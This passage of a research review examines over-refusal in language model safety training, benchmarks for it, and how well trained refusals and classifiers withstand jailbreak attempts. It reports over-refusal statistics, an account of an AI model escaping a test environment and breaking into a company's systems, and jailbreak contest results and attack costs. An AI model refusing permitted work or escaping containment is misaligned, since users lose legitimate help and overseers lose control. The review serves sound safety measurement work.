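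| Model | Harmful requests: SORRY-Bench | Harmless prompts: OR-Bench, hard set | Harmless prompts: FalseReject test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 94.7 → 95.6 | 44.6 → 64.7 | 57.4 → 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 91.8 → 94.7 | 53.3 → 77.5 | 65.5 → 99.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 32.9 → 97.8 | 98.3 → 100.0 | 97.3 → 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 44.4 → 96.7 | 97.8 → 99.9 | 96.7 → 100.0 |

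The chat models handled many more harmless prompts without becoming less safe. They gained about 20 to 24 points on OR-Bench. This is better evidence than their larger gains on FalseReject's own test, because that test's prompts came from the same pipeline as the training data.

For the reasoning models, the main change was in safety, which is surprising because every added prompt was supposed to be harmless. The answers probably explain the change, since each one also states which uses of the information would be unsafe. The models could learn from these statements to look for danger in a request, even without any harmful prompts in the new data.

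However, the score makes it hard to tell whether the models learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It counts safe partial answers as satisfactory for both kinds of request, along with refusals of harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones. A model that gave a safe partial answer to everything would therefore score 100% on both. The FalseReject target answers encourage this kind of response, and the main training results don't report full answers separately. Users with harmless questions may therefore get fewer refusals but more warnings.

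The team also recommends Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing the prompts and chat answers, and used it as the judge. People largely agreed with its verdicts in a validation study, but it may still have scored answers higher for being in a familiar style.

### Refusing only part of a topic

Some developers want a model to refuse certain requests about a topic and answer others. For example, a public-sector assistant might have to explain an election but refuse to write propaganda about it. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Multiverse Computing trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. The paper is the company's own account of its method.

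Training on refusals alone made the model refuse requests far beyond the intended topic. One version's refusal rate on the targeted political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, although all the training requests were about politics. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%, so its general safety scores improved largely because it was refusing so much more.

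To teach the model to refuse a narrower set of requests, the team generated pairs of prompts about the same event or institution. The harmless prompt asks for facts or an explanation, and the harmful one asks for persuasion or propaganda. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data reduced refusals of harmless prompts in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The new pairs came from an earlier version of the same pipeline, so they may resemble the training pairs more closely than real users' questions would.

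For the harmless examples, the training doesn't simply teach the model to copy an answer. It keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model:

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \underset{t}{\text{average}} \sum_{v} P_0(v \mid x_{<t}) \log \frac{P_0(v \mid x_{<t})}{P_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here P₀ is the original model's probability for each possible next token v, P_θ is the probability in the model being trained, and x_{<t} is the text so far. For example, if the original model would start with help 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time, and safety training shifts this to 50% each, the loss at that token is about 0.37. If the probabilities haven't changed, the loss is zero. This loss protects helpful behaviour without requiring a perfect written answer, but it also preserves any mistaken refusals the original model made.

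The source of the harmless answers also mattered. In one comparison, the team used about 5,000 prompts and answers from SafeChain, then replaced the answers with Qwen's own after checking that Qwen's were not refusals. XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers on the general tests rose modestly. Nearly all the prompts were the same, so the improvement probably came from the new answers or the check.

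The pairs mainly reduced refusals of prompts similar to those in the pairs. In a later comparison using checked answers, they reduced refusals of harmless prompts in new pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but Qwen's XSTest refusal rate stayed at 13.2%. On a DeepSeek-R1 model, refusals in the new pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while the XSTest rate rose from 18.0% to 19.2%. Teaching a model to answer harmless questions on one topic, such as politics, may therefore not stop it refusing them on another, such as killing weeds.

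### Which harmless examples, and how many?

A November 2026 comparison suggests that a small dataset can do well if half of it consists of difficult harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built Less is Safer, a set of 2,400 examples. For the harmful half, they used a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics such as fraud or biological weapons. They repeatedly picked the prompt from TRIDENT-Edge that added the most new safety-related features per word. Counting features per word kept long attack prompts from dominating the selection.

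For the other half, they rewrote 1,200 harmless prompts from OR-Bench until a safety classifier flagged them but a stronger judge model still rated them harmless. The target answers help with the harmless part and avoid or redirect anything risky.

The table shows average results over six sets of harmful prompts and five tests of over-refusal, in percent. Lower is better.

| Training data | Llama 3.1: unsafe answers | Llama 3.1: harmless refused | Qwen3.5: unsafe answers | Qwen3.5: harmless refused |
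|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer (2,400) | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.1 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full (19,000) | 2.0 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 40.4 |

Training on TRIDENT-Edge, which contains only harmful prompts, produced the safest models and the most over-refusal. Eight times as much of this data raised over-refusal on Qwen but slightly lowered it on Llama. Bianchi and colleagues found that over-refusal rises with the amount of safety data, but this effect seems to level off at some point, after which the mix of harmful and harmless examples matters more than the total amount.

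Refusal rates differed widely between the tests, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the model trained on WildJailbreak refused 6.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 48.7% of FalseReject's, while the model trained on Less is Safer refused 34.8% and 10.5%. Many of WildJailbreak's plain harmless prompts follow XSTest's categories, and Li and colleagues based their rewriting process on FalseReject's. Each model therefore refused less often on the test that its training data resembled. López-Ávila and colleagues found the same pattern with their political pairs.

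The smaller dataset also gave less protection against attack prompts. In the S-Eval test, the Qwen model trained on Less is Safer answered 26.2% of these prompts unsafely, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on the full TRIDENT-Edge. The smaller dataset's better balance came partly from the model giving more harmful answers.

No single share of harmless data is correct across these studies. Gupta and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but their models still refused many harmless ones. In the political experiment, about 5,000 harmless examples were enough to correct one boundary alongside more than 32,000 refusals. A developer probably gains more by finding the harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses and adding similar examples than by adjusting the overall ratio.

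### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

If a model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones is fixed, it can lower attack success only by refusing more harmless prompts. Suppose the model estimates how harmful each prompt is and refuses those above a threshold. Its estimates for harmless lookalikes and harmful prompts form two bell curves, with centres two standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the centres gives an attack success rate and an over-refusal rate of 16% each. Moving it half a standard deviation toward caution cuts attack success to 7% but raises over-refusal to 31%.

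Better data could instead move the curves apart. If their centres were three standard deviations apart and the threshold were in the middle, both error rates would be 7%. In practice, it matters whether safety data mainly moves the threshold or helps the model distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

The best evidence for a built-in trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones comes from experiments on models' internal states. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) identified patterns in these states for 11 types of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The patterns differed, but strengthening any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The choice of pattern mainly changed how the model worded its refusal.

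This experiment shows that a model's tendency to refuse can rise or fall for all prompts together. But the intervention pushed every prompt in the same direction, so it could only move the threshold for refusal. Training can also change how the model interprets a prompt before it decides whether to refuse. The experiment therefore explains why crude safety training causes over-refusal, but it doesn't show that better training must do the same.

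The remedies also made models less safe. Harmful answers increased when Xue and colleagues added matched lookalikes and when Gupta and colleagues added harmless prompts written in the form of attacks. The political pairs lowered refusals of harmful prompts by about four points. In each case, the added examples probably shifted the model's threshold for refusing at least a little.

But refusals of harmless prompts often fell much more than refusals of harmful ones, which is hard to explain by a change in the threshold alone. In the political experiment, they fell by 29 points and four points respectively. Under the bell-curve model, the original refusal rates of 32.9% for harmless prompts and 91.9% for harmful ones put the centres of the two curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart, and the new rates put them about 2.9 apart. The language model had become better at distinguishing harmless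 prompts from harmful ones, at least for prompts like those in the pairs.

WildJailbreak's results also suggest that much of the over-refusal in models trained on current datasets comes from poorly matched data. Adding harmless examples nearly eliminated the high refusal rate of the model trained only on harmful ones, and it made unfamiliar "Do Anything Now" attacks less successful. If the added examples had only lowered the model's threshold for complying, those attacks would have succeeded more often.

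Better matching of harmful and harmless examples can't remove all of these refusals. Two people can send the same request, one meaning harm and the other not, and more lookalikes won't help the model tell them apart because the text is identical. For such requests, the developer has to either choose between refusing some harmless users and helping some harmful ones, or train the model to give a safe partial answer, which can add extra warnings.

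## How is over-refusal measured, and how do current models score?

A test of over-refusal needs harmless prompts that models tend to refuse and a rule for deciding which answers count as refusals. Tests differ in both, so the same model can look well balanced on one test and overcautious on another. Most of the studies above used XSTest or OR-Bench.

### XSTest: contrasts written by hand

*XSTest* (2023) measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones with similar wording, all written by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues. The harmful prompts identify models that simply answer everything. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task. When researchers gave it to Llama 2 in 2026, the model refused to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

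*XSTest* attributes these refusals to *lexical overfitting*, meaning that models react too strongly to certain words and phrases. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the models in Xue and colleagues' experiment kept refusing after the wording changed.

The test is so small that each refusal moves the rate by 0.4 percentage points. A model that refuses ten prompts scores 4%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 7%. The test is also now too easy for good models, so it no longer separates them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, a catalogue entry with results for 81 models, marks it as saturated. Developers have had access to the prompts since 2023 and can train on them or on close imitations, such as the plain harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

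### OR-Bench: prompts written by models

Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench with language models, which let them include more than 300 times as many harmless prompts as XSTest. A model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and other models then removed any that still seemed unsafe. This left about 80,000 harmless prompts. A separate set of 655 harmful prompts serves the same purpose as XSTest's harmful half.

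The hard subset has 1,319 prompts labeled harmless that strong models of the time refused. It separates models better than the full set does, but a 30% refusal rate on it doesn't mean that a model refuses 30% of sensitive questions, because Cui and colleagues left out the prompts that those strong models answered. Models assigned the labels, so some of the prompts may be harmful, and a model that rightly refuses them will look overcautious.

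Some studies report a single refusal rate for harmful and harmless prompts combined, which doesn't measure over-refusal. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, ran four models on all 450 XSTest prompts, and GPT-4.1 refused 41%. A model that refused every harmful prompt and no harmless ones would refuse 44%. The reasoning model o4-mini refused 76%, so it must have refused more than half of the harmless prompts even if it refused every harmful one. The same study gives the size of OR-Bench's hard subset as 1,319 in one place and 1,974 in another, probably because the larger figure includes the 655 harmful prompts.

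### What counts as a refusal?

Many answers fall between full help and outright refusal. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one version of Llama 2 called the question "not meaningful" without declining to answer. A search for stock refusal phrases would probably count that response as help.

In the original XSTest evaluation, two people and GPT-4 graded answers on a scale with levels between a full answer and a refusal. Mittal used a cheaper combination of a program and a judge model. The program searched each answer for 48 refusal phrases and passed it to the judge only if it contained one of them and was longer than 200 characters. It counted any answer under 30 characters as a refusal, so it would misclassify a correct one-word answer. It also counted a request as refused if the cloud provider's filter blocked it before the model could answer. Including blocked requests makes sense for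 measuring what users experience, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know how safety training changed the model.

Two larger studies relied on judge models throughout. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used a judge to classify responses as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, with evasive answers counted as refusals. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used one to decide whether the model had refused a harmless prompt or engaged with its substance.

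The same answer can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. For example, a model asked how much of a common painkiller is dangerous might explain that overdoses damage the liver, but give no amount and recommend asking a pharmacist. A phrase search would count this as an answer, while a grader using XSTest's scale could count it as a partial refusal. FalseReject's scoring would accept it as a safe partial answer. The judges in the two 2026 studies would have to classify it as either an answer or a refusal.

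### An audit of older open models

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas published their audit of 7.1 million answers from open models, including several generations of Llama and Qwen and smaller models from Europe, the Middle East, India, Korea and Japan. The prompts came from XSTest, OR-Bench and two datasets about demographic groups. All the models are old by current standards, but few other studies measure both error rates on so many prompts.

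The table shows some of the results in percent. The last column corrects the published XSTest rates, which are all multiples of 1/450. This suggests that the researchers divided the number of refused harmless prompts by all 450 prompts instead of by the 250 harmless ones. If so, the true rates are 1.8 times as high.

| Model | OR-Bench: harmless refused | OR-Bench: harmful answered | XSTest: harmless refused, as published | XSTest: harmless refused, corrected |
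|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7 | 11.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 17.6 |
| Teuken-7B | 4.6 | 9.0 | 11.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3 | 29.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

OR-Bench and XSTest can rank models in opposite orders. Airavata, a model from India, refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and hardly any of those in XSTest, while the European model Teuken did much worse on XSTest. Qwen2.5-7B did well on both tests and answered almost no harmful prompts.

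Over-refusal also affected some groups of people more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message expressing pride in being Jewish.

To check the grading, Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. The correlation between their over-refusal rates was 0.990, but for harmful compliance it was only 0.356. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.11% of harmful prompts by one judge's grades and 1.12% by the other's. The grades differed most on answers that contained a disclaimer or gave indirect help.

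One of the researchers also graded 50 answers by hand, reportedly all cases where the judges had disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. If the judges disagreed on all 50, these figures can't both be right, because the researcher could agree with at most one judge per answer. The check therefore gives little guidance on which judge to trust.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that several widely used safety classifiers tend to treat refusal wording as evidence that an answer is harmless, even when the rest of the answer is harmful. They trace this to training data such as WildGuardMix, where all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". This error makes a model look safer than it is, especially if it has learned to apologise and then help. Developers who reduce over-refusal by training a model to give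 cautious answers instead of refusals could therefore underestimate any resulting loss of safety.

### New prompts for newer models

SSP-Bench, from September 2026, generates new prompts so that models can't have seen them in training. For the over-refusal test, a language model used material from Wikipedia and existing sets of harmless prompts to write harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Automatic checks removed questions that were off topic, wrongly labelled or poorly written. After each of eight rounds, three small models answered the questions, and the results guided the next round. This produced 950 candidates, and the researchers chose 684 of them.

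The selection favoured prompts on which models disagreed. If a share p of the models answers a prompt, its *separability* is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half of the models answer and falls to zero when they all do. The selection also considered difficulty, variety and distance from older test prompts, but gave separability the most weight. The test therefore distinguishes models well, but its refusal rates don't show how often models refuse sensitive questions in general.

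The labels seem unusually reliable. Two people checked 200 of the harmless prompts, and both considered 198 harmless. The other two concerned clinical terms for suicide methods and the ways smugglers hide drugs. Experts disputed far more of the harmless labels in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Still, even a 1% error rate makes a gap of a few tenths of a point between two models meaningless.

Deniz and colleagues ran the test on 24 models, using commercial services in March and April 2026. Several of the commercial models were small or fast versions, which the paper lists under shorter names. For example, its "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini and its "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model handled safely and the percentage of harmless ones it answered, so higher is better in both columns.

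| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4 | 87.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3 | 67.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1 | 83.9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.9 | 92.8 | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 98.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 96.1 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5 | 100.0 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.7 | 98.7 | 2.3 |

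The last column gives the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, calculated from these scores with the bell-curve model from the previous section. Gemini 3 Flash has no value because the distance can't be calculated from a score of 100%. The figures are rough, but they suggest that Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are about equally good at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones and differ mainly in their threshold for refusing.

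All five Qwen3.5 models handled 98% to 99% of the harmful prompts safely but answered only 79% to 84% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's small models became more permissive between versions. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 32.2% of the harmless prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 3.2%, while unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose from 0.7% to 6.8%. The separation grew from 2.9 to 3.3, so the newer model also got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

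Over-refusal varied by subject. On average, the models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination, 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, and 3.3% of those about illegal activities. This fits the audit's results on ToxiGen. Developers may have trained their models with more matched harmless examples about crime than about identity, but neither study tested this.

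Memorisation doesn't seem to have raised the models' scores on older tests. If it had, they should have scored lower on the new prompts, but all 24 models answered at least as large a share of the new prompts as of the older ones. This is weak evidence, because the new prompts may be easier.

Deniz and colleagues found that the ranking of models on the new prompts agreed fairly well with the ranking on OR-Bench (Kendall's τ = 0.60) but not with the one on XSTest (τ = −0.16, which could easily be due to chance). Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The XSTest ranking probably didn't agree because most models now score so well on that test that a few prompts decide their order. OR-Bench may also have agreed better because its prompts, like the new ones, were written by language models.

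### Do safer models refuse more harmless prompts?

The results of the two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether safer models over-refuse more. In SSP-Bench, safety and over-refusal had a rank correlation of 0.836, so safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. In the audit, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, which suggests no relationship.

Both figures depend heavily on which models they include. The SSP-Bench correlation appears to leave out the four Gemma 3 models, which refused very few harmless prompts for their level of safety. The paper's results for all 24 models give a correlation of about 0.77. The audit's correlation depends on Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of about −0.4, meaning that models that over-refused more tended to answer fewer harmful prompts. That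 pattern could be chance, because there are so few models.

The harmful prompts also differed. OR-Bench's are mostly undisguised, and nine of the models in the audit answered fewer than one in 200 of them, so extra caution could hardly improve their scores. SSP-Bench's include disguised ones, and safety scores ranged from 51.7% to 99.4%. Most likely, caution makes a model little safer against plain requests but noticeably safer against requests that are harder to judge, as complex attack instructions are designed to be.

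Neither correlation shows that a developer has to accept more over-refusal to make a particular model safer. The models differ in training data, size and policy, and they aren't independent evidence because several come from the same family.

SSP-Bench's safety scores are also less certain than its over-refusal scores. One of the paper's tables gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a safety rate of 93.2% and another gives 89.1%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 85.5% and 13.5%. A second judge, Llama Guard 4, rated 96.0% of answers safe on average across 20 models, compared with 75.1% for the main judge. Both judges' scores put the models in mostly the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates.

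### Combining the two rates into one score

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 and describes it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five tests into a single number. Four are versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, and the fifth is the firm's own test of whether refusals withstand common attack techniques. The index scores models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same types of harm.

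The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and help with weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. This narrow scope makes its labels easier to defend but excludes much of the area where SSP-Bench found the most over-refusal, so a model could score well on the index and still refuse many harmless questions about race or politics.

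Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' services and runs open models locally without separate safety classifiers, so comparisons between the two groups partly reflect the filters around the commercial models.

The score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. In its simplest form, such a score is:

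$$S = w \cdot R + (1 - w) \cdot C$$

Here R is the percentage of harmful prompts handled safely, C is the percentage of harmless prompts answered, and w is the weight on safety. The choice of w can decide which model scores higher. With equal weights, the SSP-Bench results give Claude Haiku 4.5 a score of 95.0 and Qwen3.5-27B a score of 91.5. With w = 0.8, Qwen leads by 96.1 to 93.9. The order changes at about w = 0.69.

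That point also depends on the judge. In SSP-Bench's comparison of judges, it would be 0.58 using the main judge's safety rates for these two models and 0.96 using Llama Guard 4's. A leaderboard could therefore reverse the ranking by changing its judge while keeping the same weight and the same model answers.

A heavy weight on safety can also give useless models high scores. A model that refused everything would score 80 at w = 0.8, while Gemini 3 Flash would score 64.4. Publishing both rates next to the combined score avoids this problem because readers can apply their own weights.

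HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, averages XSTest with tests of harmful requests to produce a single safety score. Across ten models, Deniz and colleagues found that XSTest results had a negative rank correlation (τ = −0.51) with safety on their new prompts. Including XSTest in the average therefore tended to lower the scores of the models that handled harmful requests best.

### From test scores to real users

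An over-refusal rate that looks low can still affect many people, because most users ask for nothing harmful. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If the model refuses 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, it blocks 999 of them. Even if it also refuses 95 of the harmful requests, 91% of its refusals are mistakes.

This calculation requires the over-refusal rate for all traffic, which none of these tests provides, because their prompts are meant to provoke refusals and most real requests are nothing like them. To use a test score, a developer also has to know how common such prompts are. If 1% of the harmless requests resembled SSP-Bench's prompts and each model answered all the others, Qwen3.5-27B would refuse about 161 harmless requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 32. At their SSP-Bench safety rates, Qwen would answer about one of the 100 harmful requests unsafely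 and Claude about seven.

Choosing Qwen would therefore block about 129 more harmless requests to prevent six more unsafe answers. That could be worthwhile if the harmful requests were about weapons, but might not be if they were mostly about insults. A weighted score isn't enough to decide between the models, because it reflects neither how common each kind of request is nor how serious the mistakes are.

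Over-refusal is a bigger problem for people whose ordinary work resembles wrongdoing. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, complains that cloud models refuse to analyse malicious software or explain a working attack, which delays security teams during an emergency. His main example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and the company lost time switching to an open model, GLM-5.2.

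Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, the threat research group of a company that sells security products, and gives no refusal rates. The complaint is plausible, but attackers can send the same requests as defenders, so better training data can't settle every case. A provider could instead give verified security teams access to a less restricted model. Bianco also advises organisations to track refusals in their own work. For a security team, this would be more informative than an XSTest or OR-Bench score because it would cover the prompts its analysts actually send.

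## How well do trained refusals hold against persistent attackers?

Most of the tests described so far use a fixed list of prompts, but a real attacker can repeat a request, revise it after a refusal, or study a defence and design an attack to defeat it. Even a good score on held-out attacks doesn't show how well a model would withstand these methods.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared fixed benchmarks with tests driven by an attacker. The project's website, *A Safety Report*, reports strong benchmark scores but much lower "worst-case safety" under attack, apparently the share of harmful requests on which a model withstood every attack. GPT-5.2 did best at 82%, while Doubao 1.8 scored 12% and Grok 4.1 Fast 4%. The models often resisted attacks built from fixed templates but were highly vulnerable to multi-turn attackers such as X-Teaming. *The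 Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also get past published defences.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate for one attempt can become a high one over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from the testing company Gray Swan, gives single-attempt rates for 54 models. Its tests use single-turn and multi-turn attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and the company keeps the prompts private so developers can't train on them. The table applies the formula to the tracker's November 2026 results for two models. All figures are percentages.

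| Model and type of misuse | One attempt (measured) | 10 attempts (calculated) | 50 attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4 | 13 | 51 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9 | 25 | 77 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7 | 44 | 95 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2 | 47 | 96 |

By this calculation, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need 12 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon, and 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra. Better training can therefore delay attackers even if it can't stop every attack.

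The formula assumes that attempts are independent, though, which is doubtful. If a model refuses some requests every time, repeating them achieves nothing and the formula overstates the risk. It understates the risk if an attacker learns from each refusal and has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

### Repeating the same request

In a December 2026 test, Arena, a platform best known for ranking models by users' votes, measured the effect of repetition alone. It took 735 harmful requests involving hacking, fraud or invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It then gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The models worked as agents with tools in a sandbox without internet access, and other models graded the results.

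According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. They complied at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests. If every run had an independent 15% chance of compliance, that figure would have been about 56%, or somewhat lower after allowing for differences between the models. For the least resistant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the rate rose from 44.2% per run to 68.3% across five runs, compared with the 95% expected if runs were independent.

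Most of the variation is probably between requests. Suppose a model always refuses 70% of the requests and complies half the time with the other 30%. It would comply in 15% of runs, and over five runs it would comply at least once with 29% of requests. These figures almost exactly match Arena's averages. In that case, further repetition would gain the attacker almost nothing. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but most refusals in this test seem to have been stable, while a minority depended on chance.

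The models also differed greatly in how often they complied. Inkling 2 Small did so in 3.6% of runs and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4%. On average, the models helped with fraud more often (18.9%) than with hacking (11.6%).

A model's first action predicted compliance even better. Models that immediately used a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when they first replied in text. In 29.5% of cases, a model eventually refused but had already used a tool. Writing first may give a model a chance to recognise the harm, or models may go straight to tools on requests they have already failed to recognise as harmful. Either way, a refusal after the first action may be too late, and most of the safety datasets above teach refusals only in conversation.

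Arena calls the results a preview. Because it repeated each request without changing it, its figures say little about an attacker who adapts.

### Attackers who learn

Public contests test persistence more realistically. In Gray Swan's contest of 16–27 November 2026, which counted each user message as an attempt, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

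Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever broke a model. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of breaking a model at least once. Many participants may have given up after a few messages, but skill probably also mattered a great deal. The average success rate across all participants therefore understates the risk from the best attackers.

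Attackers can still break a model when their average success rate is low, as an earlier contest shows. In spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes against 22 models, a rate of 3.4%. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, apparently describes the same contest and reports that attackers eventually broke every agent.

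*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) measures persistence another way, by what it costs to find a reliable attack. FAR.AI built a toolkit that generates attacks automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which it defines as reusable attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity.

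| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber attacks, $58 for one that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The gap between the models is far too large to depend on the details of the cost estimate. The absolute figures are less certain because they assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit with little effort or expertise. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, and it warns that the absence of a known universal jailbreak doesn't certify a model as secure. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

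A model can do well on this measure and still fail sometimes. Single attempts against GPT-6.2 Sol, a later model in the same line as GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 2.3% of the time in Gray Swan's chemical test and 3.3% in its biological one. Getting one harmful answer is much easier than finding an attack that works on most requests in a domain. The universal measure is probably more informative for complicated crimes such as making a weapon, where an attacker needs many correct answers, but a single answer may be enough for a scam message.

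### What filters add

None of the scores for commercial models measures trained refusals alone. Providers also put classifiers around a model to screen prompts and answers, and they can limit the number of attempts by suspending accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. If a provider closed an account after ten attempts, then by the formula an attacker would have a 13% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and a 44% chance against Gemini 4 Neon's. An attacker can open another account, but that takes time and may attract attention.

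The clearest evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It describes a system with one classifier trained to read prompts and another trained to read answers as the model writes them. The second classifier estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

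The training data for these classifiers resembles the safety datasets in earlier sections. The team starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemistry, it permits explaining a school lesson but not purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for both permitted and restricted content. The team then translates and rewords them, adds known kinds of attack and has a model invent new ones. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted content essential for limiting over-refusal, much as harmless lookalikes are in a chat model's dataset.

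The team first tested an early version of the classifiers with a contest that invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But this version refused many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical one and tested it automatically on held-out attacks related to chemical weapons. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate on these attacks from 14% to more than 95%.

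The same model ran with and without the classifiers, so the comparison isolates their effect. The classifiers stopped at least 94% of the attacks that got past the model's own refusals. The result covers only one older model and one narrow subject, so trained refusals may not be this weak in general. Still, it shows that a system can look very robust even when its trained refusals stop few of the attacks.

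The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the old system because it judged answers without seeing the prompts. The researchers replaced its two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and the answer together.

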